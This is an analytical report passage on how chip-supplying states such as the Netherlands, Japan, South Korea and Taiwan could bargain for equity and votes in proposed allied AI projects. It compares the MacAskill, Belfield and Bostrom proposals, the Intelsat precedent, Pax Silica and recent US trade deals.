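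In other respects the chokepoint states are better placed than Belgium and Canada were. ASML is harder to replace than a uranium deposit, because prospectors can find a new deposit in a few years. Uranium had almost no commercial use, so the Trust could insist on a price based on costs. AI processors have many buyers, and South Korea's memory makers already charge far more than their costs. Secrecy would also be less of a handicap, because everybody knows what the chips are for and a Dutch minister can complain about American demands in parliament.

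Belgium weakened its claim most by giving the buyers first refusal on its uranium for more than ten years in return for a promise they had to keep only later, when they had other sources of ore. A chokepoint state would make the same mistake if it guaranteed its exports for a decade in return for "fair access" to future AI. SK hynix's contracts for 2027 and 2028 also commit supplies in advance, but they are much shorter, and the buyers have to pay as the memory arrives.

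## What do proposed AI projects and current agreements offer these countries?

None of the leading proposals for an allied AI project would give a country free equity in return for exporting essential chip inputs. The Netherlands would have to pay for its shares, just as a country with no role in chipmaking would. In return for supplying its chipmaking machines, it could get a founding seat or, in one version, the right to buy shares with extra votes. The agreements governments have signed so far offer less, and in the largest of them, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan promise money to the United States.

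### Nine founders and a majority owner

William MacAskill's proposal, which Forethought published in January 2026, is the most specific. The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are included because they already share intelligence with one another, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) because chipmaking depends on them. All nine would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission.

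| Who holds the equity | Share | Do they pay? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes, in proportion |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes, in proportion |
| Non-founding members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Yes |
| All countries that follow the project's rules | 10% | No |

The eight smaller founders would hold an average of just under 1.9% each. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that cost, an average founder would pay about $21 billion, slightly more than its share of the project, because the paying members also have to cover the 10% that other countries get free. The draft treaty allows payment in goods, so the Dutch government could contribute about 60 of ASML's newest machines, but it would have to buy them first.

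In the five-country example, a chokepoint state gets 20 when an embargo is certain and 4 when trade is certain to continue. A 1.9% stake is less than a tenth of the first figure and less than half of the second.

MacAskill gives two main reasons for the American majority. He doubts the United States would accept less, because it already dominates AI and would probably still do so without a joint project. A majority owner can also make most decisions quickly. He says the United States might join partly because other countries could threaten to withhold chips and lithography machines. These threats might not need to be very credible, he adds, because those countries would be asking for so little.

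That last point is reasonable, but it also suggests the suppliers could ask for more. If the United States took the threats seriously enough to accept outside oversight of its most important technology, it would presumably also give up more than 1.9% to avoid them. In the five-country example, even a one-in-ten chance of an embargo is worth 1.6 points to each supplier, nearly as much as the 1.9% stake itself.

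Besides equity, the founders other than the United States would host half of the project's computing power. That averages about 6% each, more than three times their average share of the equity. A Dutch government that cared more about access than dividends might value this more than the equity.

Taiwan would not be a founder. MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join, although one reason he gives for the United States to take part is a guaranteed place near the front of TSMC's queue. Taiwan could apply later, under the name Chinese Taipei, and buy some of the 23%. The right to buy frontier chips is a benefit of membership, so the treaty would not guarantee Taiwan access to the processors it makes unless it joined.

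### Who could block a decision

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these, because everyone else together would have only 48%. The Netherlands could not block one alone, but any four founders could do so together, because only five would remain. Those four could be the chip suppliers, or they could be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

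The voting-power index that Shapley and Shubik applied to the Security Council can measure this. Suppose non-founding members always provide any missing votes, so a major decision needs only the United States and five other founders. If the founders join in random order, the United States completes the winning group whenever it comes sixth or later, which is four of the nine possible positions.

| | United States | Each other founder | The four chip suppliers together |
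|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Major decisions, all voting separately | 44.4% | 6.9% | 27.8% |
| Major decisions, the four suppliers voting as a bloc | 46.7% | 1.7% for each of the four outside the bloc | 46.7% |

Voting together would therefore give the suppliers much more power once the project existed, regardless of how forming a bloc affected their position in the earlier talks. Together they could block any major decision, but they would still need the support of the United States and one other founder to pass one.

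All of this depends on the rule that six founders must agree. MacAskill includes it in his main text, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, the four suppliers, with about 7.5% between them, could block a decision only if other members joined them. The United States could also have more than 52% of the votes, because companies may buy equity but may not vote. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the voting shares would total 78, and the United States would have exactly two-thirds of them, enough to make every decision alone under the draft treaty. Adding the six-founder rule to the treaty should therefore matter more to the Netherlands than whether it gets 1.9% or 2.5%.

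The proposal also includes physical safeguards. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill does not specify how many leaders would have to act together to use them. If one were enough, the Netherlands would have a veto over whether the project kept running, and would keep that veto even after another company learned to make EUV machines.

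### The satellite model

MacAskill bases his proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. Members invested in the system, earned a return, and received satellite service and access to the technology. Their votes depended on their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic.

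The United States started with just over 60% of the votes. New members could take no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share above half. But 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then go ahead without Europe.

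Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the Americans got these terms by promising to renegotiate them later. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans preferred to wait before settling the permanent rules. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it.

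MacAskill's eight smaller founders would have less equity than the allies that joined Intelsat in 1964, but could block decisions more easily. Those allies had almost 40% of the votes, and allies holding more than two-thirds of that share had to object to stop an important decision. MacAskill's smaller founders would have only 15%, but any four of the eight could stop one.

However, the allies of the 1960s had a much weaker claim than the countries that control chip inputs have now. European governments considered threatening to build their own satellite system, but realised they couldn't. The United States could have gone ahead alone, and chose partners mainly to win influence in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It needed other countries to provide radio frequencies and ground stations, but not satellites. In AI, as Forethought notes, TSMC and ASML supply things the United States cannot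 currently replace, so their countries should get better terms than Intelsat offered.

Renegotiation is also riskier for a country that supplies chip inputs than it was for the Europeans. MacAskill's treaty would last until 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first. The Europeans gained by waiting because they were catching up, but a supplier country might have lost its leverage by the time the treaty ends.

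### Consultation or shares

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University would give suppliers a place in the project but no formal vote. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he describes a partnership between the United States, its allies (including Taiwan and the other three chokepoint states) and the leading AI and chip companies. He thinks formal voting would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so the US government would probably consult its partners and then decide. The partners could object or leave.

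His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States divided its partners into three tiers. Those that paid more got the aircraft earlier, received more of the technology and could bid for more of the work. Supplying parts did not protect Turkey, whose companies made more than 900 of them. The United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and found other manufacturers. An EUV machine would be much harder to replace than a fuselage or landing-gear part.

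Belfield sees two practical benefits for suppliers. The project would commit to buying next-generation chips before they were made, so TSMC and ASML could expand with less risk. Each partner country might also receive its own copy of the trained model to run under supervision, much as a nuclear power station receives enriched fuel. But he would put the data centres in the United States, so a supplier would have none of the project's computing power on its own soil if its relations with the United States broke down.

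He does think the suppliers have some leverage. If the United States excluded them, they could take their inputs to a rival project with European money, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he doubts this threat is fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, and he doubts British or French nuclear forces could replace that protection.

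In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, instead of an intergovernmental project. People and governments everywhere could buy shares in them, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. A chokepoint state would pay the same price as everyone else. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC have already invested in Anthropic in much this way, and Bostrom says the current situation roughly approximates his model.

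He does leave one opening for suppliers. The company could issue several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and the United States could use the right to buy the most powerful class to reward countries that helped it restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. His numbers are only illustrative, but they show how far votes and profits could diverge. If the United States and the four chokepoint states each held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares, and the public held the other 95% in ordinary ones, each of the five countries would have

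1,000 / (5 × 1,000 + 95) = 19.6%

of the votes. That is close to the 20 in the five-country example, but it comes with only 1% of the profits. It isn't a veto either, because any three of the five could outvote the other two.

| | MacAskill | Belfield | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Not a founder, but may join later | Included | May buy shares |
| Supplier's share of profits | Under 2% on average, at full price | Open to negotiation | Whatever it buys |
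| Supplier's say | Any four founders can block major decisions | Consultation | Votes attached to its shares |
| Data centres | Half outside the United States | In the United States | Some in other countries |
| What the input itself earns | A founding seat | A place in the partnership and advance orders | Possibly the right to buy high-vote shares |

Belfield, Bostrom and MacAskill are mainly trying to make AI development safer and more legitimate, and none of them tried to calculate what a supplier could demand. The small shares they propose are therefore a guess about what Washington would accept, and do not rule out a determined Dutch government getting more.

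### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to an existing alliance of AI suppliers. Japan and South Korea were among the first seven signatories, and the total had reached 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026). Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* lists the members' main commitments as joint projects, shared investment and protection for sensitive technologies. These commitments cover everything from minerals and energy to chips and software.

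Pax Silica is a political declaration that gives its members no equity, no votes and no guaranteed access to American AI models. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would equal only about nine hours of SK hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

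The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that it had waited to act with its European partners, and that the European Commission signed the same day. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, had gone to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. The cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that ASML already faced enough restrictions. The Dutch were therefore using membership to protect ASML's existing sales, rather than to get a share of anything new.

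Taiwan has less formal status than its importance to the industry would suggest. The Elcano Royal Institute lists it as a guest at launch, along with the EU, Canada and the OECD. In January 2026 Taiwan and the United States signed a separate joint statement in support of the declaration. This let them cooperate without asking the other members to sign a document alongside a government most of them do not recognise.

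MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes another declaration, in which nearly three dozen countries favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Washington may ask the same of supplier countries in Europe, so closer cooperation on chips could put pressure on the Dutch to loosen European rules on AI.

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology. The Netherlands and Taiwan were not among the ten. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026) reports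 that the Financial Times expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the same week.

The declaration defines sensitive technology broadly enough to include the parts, materials and know-how behind a product, which would cover mask blanks and mirrors as well as finished chips. But it has no common list of controlled goods and sets no binding export limits. 凤凰网 reports that some EU members worry that US rules are too broad and might restrict their own technology policies.

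One of its aims, to diversify supply chains so that they depend less on any single source, could weaken the suppliers. The signatories mostly have China in mind, but Taiwan and the Netherlands are single sources too. If the members built a second source of advanced chips, replacing Taiwan would take less time.

### What Japan, South Korea and Taiwan promised

In 2025 and early 2026, three of the four chokepoint states made trade deals with the United States that involve far larger sums. In 2025 President Trump imposed or threatened high tariffs on most American trading partners, then lowered them for countries that made concessions.

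| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tariff on most goods under the deal | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Promised money | $550 billion for projects in the United States | $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding | $250 billion of company investment, plus $250 billion of credit guarantees |
| Promise on chip tariffs | No higher than any other country's rate | No worse than the terms for a chip exporter of similar size | Duty-free quotas for companies that build American factories |
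| Form | Non-binding memorandum, September 2025 | Non-binding memorandum, November 2025 | Memorandum, January 2026, and trade agreement, February 2026 |

The Japanese terms are the harshest. The American president chooses the projects, and if Japan declines to fund one, he may again raise tariffs on its goods. The two countries split a project's cash equally until it has paid out a set amount, based on the principal and interest. After that, the United States takes 90% and Japan, which provides the finance, gets 10%. In the earlier example, a sole financier could recover its money and then claim 16.7% of the surplus. The largest of the first three projects, announced in February 2026, was a $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio. It could supply electricity to American data centres, but it gives Japan no stake in the AI they run.

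To protect its currency, South Korea negotiated a $20 billion annual limit on the $200 billion it must provide in cash. It also won American approval to build nuclear-powered submarines and agreed to buy $25 billion of American weapons by 2030.

Taiwan's deal is the only one of the three built around chips. While a Taiwanese company is building an American factory, it may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying any special chip tariff. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company planning to make 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona could import the equivalent of 250,000 a month during construction and 150,000 afterwards.

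The legal basis of these bargains changed almost at once, when the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law behind most of the country tariffs did not authorise them. Trump replaced them with a temporary 10% duty under another law, which limits such duties to 150 days unless Congress extends them. In March the administration opened investigations that could support longer-lasting tariffs. The ruling did not affect the tariffs that the United States imposes on particular goods for national security reasons. These already covered cars, which are Japan's and South Korea's most important exports to the United States, and had also covered a small group of advanced AI chips since January.

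Japan and South Korea therefore still had a reason to keep their promises. In January Trump had threatened to raise South Korea's tariff back to 25% because its parliament was slow to act on the deal. In March, after the court's ruling, the parliament passed a law to finance the investments. Taiwan's trade agreement needed approval from its legislature, where the opposition has a majority. The US Senate has not ratified any of the three deals as a treaty, so a future president could abandon them easily.

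### Payment for chips or payment for protection

The countries that signed these deals control essential chip inputs, which may have helped them get better terms. The United States exempted most chips from its country tariffs from the start, and Taiwan received quotas designed for its main industry. Taiwan also got the same 15% rate as Japan and South Korea, although it has no defence treaty with the United States. Much of the promised $250 billion will buy factories that TSMC and other Taiwanese companies will own and profit from, and TSMC had announced its Arizona expansion before the deal, so the full sum should not be counted as a payment to Washington.

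But the exemption for chips is weak evidence of Taiwan's bargaining power. American companies buy those chips, directly or inside servers, so a tariff would have raised their costs whether or not Taiwan objected. Countries without comparable control over AI chips also got similar terms. Switzerland secured a 15% rate in November 2025 and promised $200 billion of investment by its companies. The EU got a 15% ceiling on most goods, including chips. The same ceiling applies to the Netherlands and to members that make no chipmaking equipment, so it doesn't show that ASML's monopoly helped in those talks.

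The other reading, that these countries were paying for access to the American market and for military protection, fits the direction of the payments better. Suppose that without a deal, Japan would lose 20 from American tariffs and the United States would lose 5. If they reach an agreement and split the 25 it saves equally, Japan ends up 7.5 worse off than before the tariffs and the United States 7.5 better off. Now suppose Japan could credibly respond by withholding photoresist, so that without a deal the United States would lose another 15 and Japan another 2. An equal split of the savings would then leave Japan only 1 worse off than before the tariffs.

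Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made no such threat in public. The deals therefore show roughly what the United States could extract from chokepoint states that did not use their inputs as leverage. They are weaker evidence of what these countries could demand if a joint project needed their consent, because in 2025 Washington was offering to remove a tariff it had imposed itself, which it could do without their inputs.

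Taiwan's quotas let its companies sell more chips to the United States duty-free if they build more factories there. Taiwan gets tariff relief now but gives up some of its leverage in the next negotiation.
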